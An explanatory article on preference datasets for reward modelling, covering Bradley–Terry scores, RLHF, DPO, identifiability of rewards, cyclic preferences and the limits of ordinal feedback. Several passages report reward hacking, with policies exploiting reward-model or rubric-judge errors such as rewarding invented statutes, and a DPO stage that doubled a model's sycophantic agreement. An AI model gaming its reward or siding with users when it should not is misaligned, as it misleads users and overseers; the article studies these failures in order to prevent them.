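# Preference data for reward modelling: what a dataset can and cannot teach

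## Preference datasets and how models are trained on them

A preference dataset is a collection of records, each with a prompt, two or more responses, and a label marking the response somebody preferred. Developers usually use these datasets late in a language model's training, after it has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They use comparisons to train for qualities that have no single correct answer to check against, such as clarity, tact or sound judgement about when to refuse. Comparisons also take fairly little effort to collect, because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

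What a model can learn from preference data depends on which responses are compared for which prompts, what the judges were asked to decide, and how carefully they decided. If a comparison is missing, even a larger model can only extrapolate from other sources, such as its earlier training.

### What one record looks like

In an invented record, the prompt is "My landlord is keeping £200 of my deposit because of scuff marks on one wall. Can they do that?" Response A is "Usually not. Light scuffs count as normal wear and tear. Ask for an itemised list of deductions, and if you still disagree, use the deposit scheme's free dispute service." Response B is "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful! Deposit rules can be complicated, so you may want to speak to a solicitor." The label is "A", which makes A the chosen response and B the rejected one.

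That label carries one bit. A is more specific than B, more confident, longer and less sympathetic. Any of these differences could have decided the label, and the record doesn't show which did. Real records have the same ambiguity. In one that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many different models, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check recent sources, which makes it more up to date but also longer and more cautious.

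Labellers often record more than a binary choice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training (the stages after next-word prediction), Nathan Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Before training, though, almost everyone reduces these answers to chosen and rejected. Some labels don't need a person. For a maths problem, a program can mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", a developer can sample one response with the instruction and one without it, then use code to check which of them complies.

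### Three distributions behind every dataset

However the labels come about, a record takes shape in the same order: somebody draws a prompt, one or more models generate responses, and a judge labels them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the dataset as a product of three probability distributions. With x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses and ℓ for the label:

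P(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)

Each factor limits the dataset in a different way. The prompt distribution determines which situations the dataset covers. If no prompt concerns housing, no label bears directly on how to advise a tenant. The response distribution determines which differences a judge sees. The label distribution determines which of those differences count in a response's favour, and it depends on who judged, under what instructions and how carefully. Spending money on one factor does not fix another; for example, expert labellers cannot choose a response that no model generated.

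Two definitions from Movva and colleagues follow from this factorisation. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the paired responses, so that labels could reveal a preference about it. In their example, if the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values, whoever labels it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the labellers chose.

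The response distribution has a large effect on what a preference dataset can teach. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations touching on their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models with high randomness, while Community Alignment had a single model write four candidates with deliberately diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while Community Alignment's pairs differ mostly in content. For example, Community Alignment responses that emphasized sustainable and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower, after adjusting for length.

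Two datasets can also favour opposite behaviours. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing the request went with a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it went with a win rate 14 points lower. The prompts differ as well as the judges, so these results don't show that the two groups of judges disagree, but a developer who pools the datasets still trains on both signals. All these figures are correlations. The judges may have chosen for other reasons, but a model trained on their choices can still learn the correlation.

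### From labels to scores

To train on the labels, a developer needs a rule that connects them to something a model can output. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a score r, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. In the notation of Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*:

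P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The symbol ≻ means "is preferable to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If judges prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, the score gap d between them satisfies 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.75, so e^(−d) = 1/3 and d = ln 3, about 1.10. If the scores are equal, the probability of preferring either response is 50%.

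A reward model is a model that outputs such a score for any prompt and response. Developers commonly build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and putting in a layer that produces a single number. They then adjust its weights to minimise the average loss over the n records, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

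The loss falls as chosen responses score further above rejected ones, but disagreement among the labels stops the gap from growing indefinitely. In the 75% example, a reward model with the correct gap of 1.10 has an average loss of about 0.56, compared with 0.69 for one that scores both responses equally and 0.80 for one that puts A ahead by 3, which implies 95% agreement. With unlimited data, the fitted model therefore reproduces the preference probabilities in the records wherever the formula can express them.

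The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a record. Scores of 4.1 and 3.0 therefore fit exactly as well as scores of 1.1 and 0. Because both responses share a prompt, a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. Liu and colleagues work through a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the response's features. The loss then contains only the weights multiplied by the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses, so fitting the model is an ordinary logistic regression on those differences. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its weight can take any value without affecting the loss.

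### Training the language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the labeller. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy, generates a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses. Since the reward model is imperfect, an unrestrained policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the average over prompts of

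E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model (typically the supervised fine-tuned one), and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The KL divergence is the average of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. If a response had probability 0.001 under the starting model and has probability 0.1 under the policy, its score has to offset a penalty of τ · ln 100, or about 4.6τ. The penalty limits the policy's drift but does not prevent it, so the reward model still has to score responses that no labeller saw. How well it can do so depends on coverage, the extent to which the dataset's responses include those the trained policy will produce.

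Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without both the separate reward model and the loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the policy that maximises the penalised objective above, r(x, y) equals τ · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt's term cancels, leaving this loss for each record:

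−ln σ( τ · ln[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − τ · ln[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Standard DPO computes its loss from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to responses already in the dataset, so it generates no new responses during training. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, but it adds no information, because it uses the same pairs and labels and the same assumption about how scores produce those labels.

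### Preference data in 2026

Post-training now uses several other signals alongside human comparisons. One is the verifiable reward, which the policy receives when a program confirms that its maths answer is correct or that its code passes a test suite. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) makes training on these rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning and follows it with a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company trains more than ten specialised teacher models, using repeated rounds of RLHF for the chat teacher, and then trains the final model to match them.

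For work that no program can check, some laboratories have moved from reward models that output only a number to generative reward models. These are language models that write out an evaluation, sometimes against a list of explicit criteria called a rubric. DeepSeek went furthest, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative judge, using only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a written constitution, a statement of the values they should have. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People are still involved, however. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Google (2026)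 includes human-preference data in its summary of what Gemini trains on.

Using rubrics or written principles changes where judgement enters the process, but the judge applying them can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a weak model graded responses against a rubric, the training reward kept rising while the reward from a reference panel levelled off. Newer judges also still use human comparisons. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) with the method of HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences, and took the RLHF data partly from HelpSteer3 and partly from Arena votes.

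DPO remains in use too, often without human labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) applies it to responses that NVIDIA sorted by whether the outcome was correct. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, places a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. For 125,000 of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user when it should not, more than doubled after DPO, and that the increase persisted through the next stage. A preference stage can thus change behaviour in unintended ways that later training may not undo.

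### Four sources of failure

When a model trained on preferences turns out badly, it helps to know which of four things went wrong, because the remedies differ.

A preference dataset may not contain the answer to a developer's question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether tenants like some sympathy with their advice, but the two responses in every pair are equally sympathetic. Ten times as many such pairs would not help. The developer would need to collect pairs that differ in sympathy or ask the judges a different question.

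A dataset may also contain the right kind of comparison but too few examples of it. If forty pairs differ only in warmth, and judges pick the warmer response in 24 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the developer cannot tell whether judges favor the warmer or the less warm response. Collecting more pairs solves this problem. With 4,000 pairs and the same 60% share, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points either way. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons required depends on the margin between the responses' true scores and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

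A third possibility is that the model cannot represent the judges' preferences, however much data it is trained on. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by three to one, matching those preferences with Bradley–Terry scores would require a gap of 1.10 at every step, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for each pair instead of three to one. Fitting these preferences requires a model that can represent cycles.

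Finally, optimising a policy against a reward model can exploit errors in the reward model that did little harm before. A reward model may rank nearly every pair in the dataset correctly and still overrate responses that cite invented statutes, because no response in the dataset did so. A policy trained to raise its score may well learn to produce such responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies were increasingly prone to exploit the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Generative judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA used a larger judge and trained it on more data.

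The invented statutes show that one of these failures can lead to another, since what looks like a fault of optimisation began as information missing from the records. Having too few records can have the same result, because a policy that seeks out the highest scores will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates by chance. What follows covers the two failures that belong to the dataset itself, missing information and too few records, and their effects on the other two. The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on pairs held back from training, is much better at exposing too few records than missing information. The held-back pairs come from the same prompts, response generators and judges as the training pairs, so they generally lack the same information.

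## Establishing what comparisons could show with unlimited data

Before paying for labels, a developer can work out what they could learn from a planned dataset if the same process of drawing prompts, generating responses and labelling them ran forever. Answering any remaining questions would require information that this process doesn't collect, however many records it produces.

### The conditional preference distribution

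Pukdee and colleagues start from this ideal case without assuming that judges have scores in mind. Write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that a record has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The same two responses can also appear with their roles exchanged, with probability P(x, y′, y). The conditional preference distribution is the share of a pair's records in which y wins:

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

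If one answer about the tenant's deposit is preferred to another in 300 of every million records, and the reverse is true in 100, then ω is 0.75. The definition is the same whether a person, a program or a pairing rule produced the labels. For a pair that never occurs, ω is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

We can't find ω by counting in a real dataset because long responses rarely recur, so a reward model has to estimate it by pooling evidence from similar pairs. ω is still the right target because it contains everything we could learn from the records about which of two responses tends to win.

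### When a single score is enough

For ten responses to one prompt, ω can hold 45 separate probabilities, one for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model has only ten scores with which to reproduce them, so the probabilities have to fit together in a particular way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that y beats y′ are e^r(x, y) divided by e^r(x, y′). Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can represent ω exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies, for every pair that occurs,

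P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The score is then r = ln h. Odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 5 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 15 to 1. If they prefer A to C by only 8 to 1, no set of scores fits, even though the judges rank the three responses consistently. A pair in which judges always prefer the same response also breaks the condition, because no finite gap in scores gives a probability of 100%.

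One way of building a dataset guarantees that the condition holds. For each prompt, the developer draws the chosen response from one pool, with probabilities p₊(y | x), and independently draws the rejected response from another, with probabilities p₋(y | x). The proof takes two lines. Independence means that

P(x, y, y′) = P(x) · p₊(y | x) · p₋(y′ | x) and P(x, y′, y) = P(x) · p₊(y′ | x) · p₋(y | x)

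Dividing one by the other cancels P(x) and leaves

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ] / [ p₊(y′ | x) / p₋(y′ | x) ]

This has the required form with h = p₊/p₋, so the score is r(x, y) = ln( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

Suppose the deposit question only ever gets three answers. Answer A advises the tenant to request an itemised list, B to reread the tenancy agreement, and C to see a solicitor.

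| Response | Probability in chosen pool | Probability in rejected pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

A beats C in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of records, and C beats A in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. A therefore wins 30 of every 32 comparisons between them, or 93.75%. The score gap of 2.71 gives the same probability. The odds also multiply correctly, since A beats B by 3 to 1, B beats C by 5 to 1, and A beats C by 3 × 5 = 15 to 1.

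These scores describe how the two pools differ, which need not match how good the responses are. B makes up 30% of the chosen pool but scores zero because it is just as common in the rejected pool. If the rejected pool instead contained 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, the scores would be −0.29 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. B would then rank first and A last, even though the chosen pool and people's opinions of the responses had not changed.

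This applies to datasets that pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's, as much of the DPO data for Olmo 3 does. If the two models sampled independently, a perfect fit to those pairs would score each response by how much more probable it is under the strong model than under the weak one. Anything the strong model does more often would raise the score, whether correct arithmetic or a particular turn of phrase.

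In ordinary human labelling, by contrast, the judge sees both responses before choosing one, so a mediocre response can be chosen because its rival was worse. Chosen and rejected responses are then not independent, and the log ratio of the pools is generally not the right score. But Bradley–Terry scores can still fit. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted scores are the judge's own, whichever responses the developer drew. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever scores can represent ω, some pair of independent pools would have produced the same ω. Independence therefore guarantees that scores will fit, but they can also fit without it.

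Pairs that a developer makes by editing one response into the other lack this guarantee, and Pukdee and colleagues call them a warning sign. Suppose an editor fixes the most obvious fault in each draft, adding sympathy to a blunt answer, replacing the sympathy in a vague answer with legal detail, and cutting a long legal answer down to a blunt one. If every record marks the revision as chosen, the three kinds of answer beat one another in a circle, which no score can represent. Even without a circle, revisions that always win would push the fitted gap between their scores and the drafts' scores up without limit. Statistical tests for independence exist, but Pukdee and colleagues expect them to be hard to apply to data as complex as text. A developer will usually learn more by finding out how the pairs were made.

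### What the usual loss recovers when no score fits

Reward-model training still produces scores when none can represent ω. Pukdee and colleagues show exactly which ones. Take a pair in which y wins a share ω of the records, and let q be the probability of that win under the model's scores. The pair's average loss is −ω ln q − (1 − ω) ln(1 − q). This splits into a part that depends only on how much the labels disagree, which no choice of scores can change, and the divergence

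KL( ω ‖ q ) = ω ln( ω / q ) + (1 − ω) ln( (1 − ω) / (1 − q) )

The divergence is zero when q equals ω and positive otherwise. Averaging it over all pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the theorem that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss selects the scores whose predicted probabilities have the smallest weighted divergence from ω. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family. If scores can represent ω, the minimum divergence is zero. Otherwise it is positive, and the fit trades off errors on some pairs against errors on others.

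The weights determine the compromise. Equal scores are the best fit to the three-to-one cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) only if the dataset contains each pair equally often. If it contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the best fit puts A 0.91 above B, with C halfway between. That model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 61% of the time, but they prefer C 75% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes this dependence on how responses are sampled one of its main objections to reward models. By Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, the objection does not apply in the ideal case where scores fit exactly, because the right scores then minimise the divergence under any weights.

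Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation where they knew the true scores. They used 16 items as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network gave each prompt-response combination a score between −1 and 1. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model with those scores. For the other, they kept the frequency of every pair but moved wins around loops of three responses, so that each response gained as many wins as it lost. No scores can represent the altered preferences, but the closest Bradley–Terry fit is still the original scores. The errors, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

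| Dataset | Records | Error in scores | Error in win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry holds | 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
| Bradley–Terry holds | 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| Bradley–Terry fails | 128 | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| Bradley–Terry fails | 131,072 | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

With more data, the scores approached the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities improved much less where the Bradley–Terry model failed, because part of the error came from the loops. The 6.6 points depend on how large Pukdee and colleagues made the loops, so the figure is not an estimate of the error on human data. The result does show that scores can converge while the predictions stay wrong. A developer would have to compare predicted win rates with actual ones to detect the problem, which requires repeated labels for the same pairs.

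### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

Even when scores fit ω perfectly, other scores may fit it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when unlimited data narrow down its possible values but don't determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The result most developers care about is the best policy.

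The constant that a developer can add to all the scores for one prompt passes this test. It changes neither the ranking of the responses nor the policy that maximises the penalised objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ), so the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor and cancels. The constant does change how scores compare across prompts, so comparisons within prompts provide no basis for treating a low average score as evidence that the model handles a prompt badly.

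Further ambiguities arise when judges compare trajectories, which are sequences of an agent's actions and the situations it passes through. The reward function gives a number to each step, and researchers usually assume that judges respond to the total. Suppose an agent searches for a flight and then either books it or gives up. One reward function gives 5 for the booking. Another gives 2 for the search and 3 for the booking, but subtracts 2 if the agent gives up after searching. Every complete trajectory has the same total under both functions, so even unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories couldn't distinguish them.

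The general form of this change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ is any function of the situation that is zero once the task has ended, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a complete trajectory, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges follow the logistic formula, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function except for two possible changes: potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at all starting points, and arbitrary rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach. Neither change affects which policies are best in the same environment.

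The unreachable steps stop being harmless if the environment changes. For example, a developer might give the agent a new tool that makes some of them possible, and the data place no limit on their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards learned from expert demonstrations, guarantees can fail even for familiar actions when the consequences of those actions change.

These results offer little reassurance when judging a dataset of text, because they assume that the data include every trajectory the agent could produce. A response may be missing from a preference dataset simply because nobody sampled it, and the trained policy may well write it.

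### Ambiguities that can change the best policy

The simplest ambiguity arises when no chain of comparisons connects two responses. Suppose the records for one prompt compare A with B and D with E, but never compare A or B with D or E. Adding 5 to the scores of both D and E leaves the loss unchanged and can move the top rank from A to D. A real reward model will still rank A against D, but only by extrapolating. With unlimited labels, comparing B with D would remove the ambiguity. With limited labels, the strength of such links, called connectivity, also matters.

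Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove three more failures for judges who compare trajectory segments by their total reward. One arises when judges never make mistakes. In their example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Judges see only outcomes, and they always prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss. They give the same labels whether the win is worth 11, which makes the gamble the better choice, or 9, which makes the safe option better.

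Judges' mistakes would help here, though mostly in theory, because under the logistic formula their frequency reveals the size of the gap. Judges would prefer the safe option to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win were worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it were worth 11, so a handful of careless clicks would hide the difference. Error-free comparisons reveal only which option is better, which is why Skalse and colleagues name them as an exception to their finding that most kinds of data suffice for choosing the best policy in a fixed environment. A better remedy is to have judges choose between the gamble itself and the safe option. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between such lotteries determine the reward function up to scale and the harmless changes already described.

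A constant added to the reward for every step can also change the best policy. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If every step's reward rises by 2, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. When judges compare only segments of equal length, the constant raises both totals by the same amount, so the labels do not change. Skalse and colleagues proved that logistic comparisons of trajectory fragments determine every reward except those for impossible steps, but their theorem allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which reveal the constant. Giving every task a fixed length prevents the constant from changing the best policy, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length.

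The third failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If each segment is one step long, as in the best-known uses of preference data with language models, the labels contain no information about it. This doesn't matter for a model that writes one answer and stops, but it does if the developer uses the same reward in a long conversation, where a pleasing reply now might leave the user worse off later.

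Knox and colleagues avoid all three problems by assuming instead that judges respond to regret, the expected reward that each action gives up compared with the best action available. Segments made entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and rank at the top, so unlimited comparisons identify the best policies even if the judges never make mistakes. Regret also predicted people's choices better than total reward did in a simple delivery game. But judges can respond to regret only if they recognise the best action, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely in tasks where the judge has little expertise.

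### What general preference models add

Some researchers reply that the problem comes from using a single score for each response. The preference model that Munos and colleagues propose takes the prompt and both responses, and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it would match ω on every pair that occurs, including pairs that form a cycle. This would be true however often each pair occurred, although with limited data the model would be more accurate on common pairs.

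Running such a model on every pair of ten responses takes 45 evaluations. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to ten by giving each response a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, if response i has the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), the log-odds that i beats j are aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. Setting every b to 1 turns this into aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of length 1.13, pointing 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 75% of the time. With enough dimensions, vectors can represent any table of pairwise log-odds.

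However, the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of responses, and a real model has to fix that number in advance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles for which the model cannot represent a further response that beats every member. In two dimensions, for example, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within half a turn of its own in one direction, but the vectors of a cycle go all the way round, so no response can beat them all. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to represent overall quality and use the vectors to represent cycles.

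The clearest experimental gains come from data that researchers designed to be cyclic. Zhang and colleagues built four such sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses, by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that honesty might decide one comparison and helpfulness the next. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the newer RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23 points over existing models with a 2-billion-parameter base.

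The evidence that these models produce better policies is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four settings and compared their answers with GPT-4-turbo's. After three rounds, the general model gave a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Its policies wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in one setting. Once the evaluation adjusted for length, the general model did worse than Bradley–Terry in all four.

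Without scores, there is also no obvious definition of the best response. Munos and colleagues instead seek a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In their example, the preferences of three nearly equal groups of people combine into a cycle, in which each of three responses beats the next by about two to one. A policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores would always give the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes could switch it to a different one. The equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time, and such a change barely affects it. Munos and colleagues think this reflects people's diversity better. But the policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, so it spreads disappointing responses across the groups instead of matching responses to people.

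A general preference model also gives the developer no more information than a reward model about responses missing from the data, and it can require comparisons of more pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so comparing A with B and B with C determines the probability that A is preferred to C. Without that assumption, the developer needs direct comparisons of A with C, or some other assumption to replace them. For ten responses, nine well-chosen pairs determine every Bradley–Terry probability, while an unrestricted table needs all 45.

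A general model also cannot explain the preferences it reproduces. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied cycles in choices made by language models. They explain the cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings, and fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to recover those orderings. A general model could reproduce the same cycles without revealing that there was more than one ordering.

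Pairwise comparisons alone may not contain enough information to separate the orderings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so if the records do not show who judged, no model of pairwise preferences can tell the populations apart. But everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer looking for an acceptable compromise would need to know which population they had, and could find out by asking one person to rank all three responses.

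## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other forms of feedback

A developer can ask judges to choose between responses, rank them, rate each one, say how strongly they prefer one, or put a price on the difference. Choices and rankings are ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better. The other methods collect cardinal feedback, which also records how much better it is. That information matters when improving some answers means making others worse.

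### When order without strength misleads

Suppose a developer must choose between two styles for a policy that answers three requests from tenants. In style A, the policy answers directly. In style B, it first checks every date and figure, which makes its answers longer.

| Request | Value of A minus value of B | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|
| Is this deduction from my deposit fair? | +1 | A |
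| Can you soften this letter to my landlord? | +1 | A |
| When must I respond to this eviction notice? | −10 | B |

Style A wins two of the three comparisons, but style B is worth 8 points more in total. Repeating the comparisons would not help, because A would go on winning two-thirds of them. A reward model that gave each style a single score would put A ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The conflict arises only because the policy uses one style throughout. If it could distinguish the eviction question from the others, it would use B there and A elsewhere, and the three labels would be enough. Much of the dispute over ordinal feedback is about how often a real policy can make such distinctions.

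*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal labels alone. Suppose one model gives better medical advice, another writes better jokes, and no available model does both. A hospital would want the first and a comedy website the second. They could still agree on which response to each prompt is better, and so produce identical labels. Any algorithm that uses only those labels must give both the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

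Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their argument, but noisy labels or overfitting could have the same effect, so a model that improved on every example may still have been possible.

To settle these trade-offs, a developer needs to measure the gaps between responses on the same scale for every prompt. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt still doesn't matter, because it doesn't change these gaps.

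### How large the loss can be

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how much a policy could lose. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that post-training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. In their setup, the language model maps each prompt to one of a limited number of internal representations, then picks a strategy, possibly at random, based only on that representation, so it treats prompts with the same representation alike.

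One theoretical limit on learning from comparisons applies even when judges never make mistakes, the developer can request any comparison at any point in training, and labels and computing power are unlimited. For every pretrained model and training algorithm, there is some objective on which the best achievable policy is worth at least a constant times √m as much as the trained one, where m is the number of strategies. This result holds when prompts greatly outnumber both strategies and representations.

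The proof uses ideas from voting theory, treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. A simplified version has 100 strategies and a policy that cannot tell any prompts apart. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy, so the policy must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this neglected strategy is worth 1 on its own group's prompts, where all others are worth almost nothing, and every strategy is worth about 0.01 on all other prompts. Always using the neglected strategy would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 per prompt. The trained policy earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the best policy is worth 5.7 times as much. With 400 strategies, twenty groups and a value of 0.0025 instead of 0.01, the ratio is 10.7. The labels don't show which group has the high-value strategy, because the rankings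 would be the same whichever group it was.

The result depends heavily on the policy's inability to tell prompts apart. In their general theorem, Zhao and colleagues replace √m with the smaller of √m and

n / ( √( n(C + k) ) + k )

where n is the number of prompts, k the number of representations, and C the logarithm of the number of ways the model could learn to map prompts to representations. With a million prompts, 100 representations and C = 10,000, the expression is about 10. If C rises to a million, it falls to about 1, and a ratio of 1 means no loss at all.

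Zhao and colleagues count every rewording of a question as a separate prompt, so there could be more prompts than even a very large model can tell apart. But the proof also needs an unusual objective that assigns prompts to groups at random, so the strategy a prompt needs is unrelated to anything the model can detect. Real needs are usually more predictable, since a question about an eviction deadline looks quite different from a request to soften a letter. The theorem shows that comparisons are not guaranteed to be enough, but it doesn't estimate the loss on ordinary tasks.

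The trade-off also depends on assuming a fixed set of strategies. Zhao and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that post-training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. A model that learned a new strategy might avoid the trade-off, for example by checking figures without making its answers longer.

### Why careful reasoning might suffer

The theorem is more worrying when the prompt doesn't show which strategy it needs. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is common in reasoning. A model that backtracks stops to recheck its working or try another approach, which lengthens every answer but corrects only some. If backtracking corrected 20% of answers and the judge preferred the shorter, direct answer in the other 80%, comparisons would favour the direct style by 4 to 1, however much better the corrected answers were.

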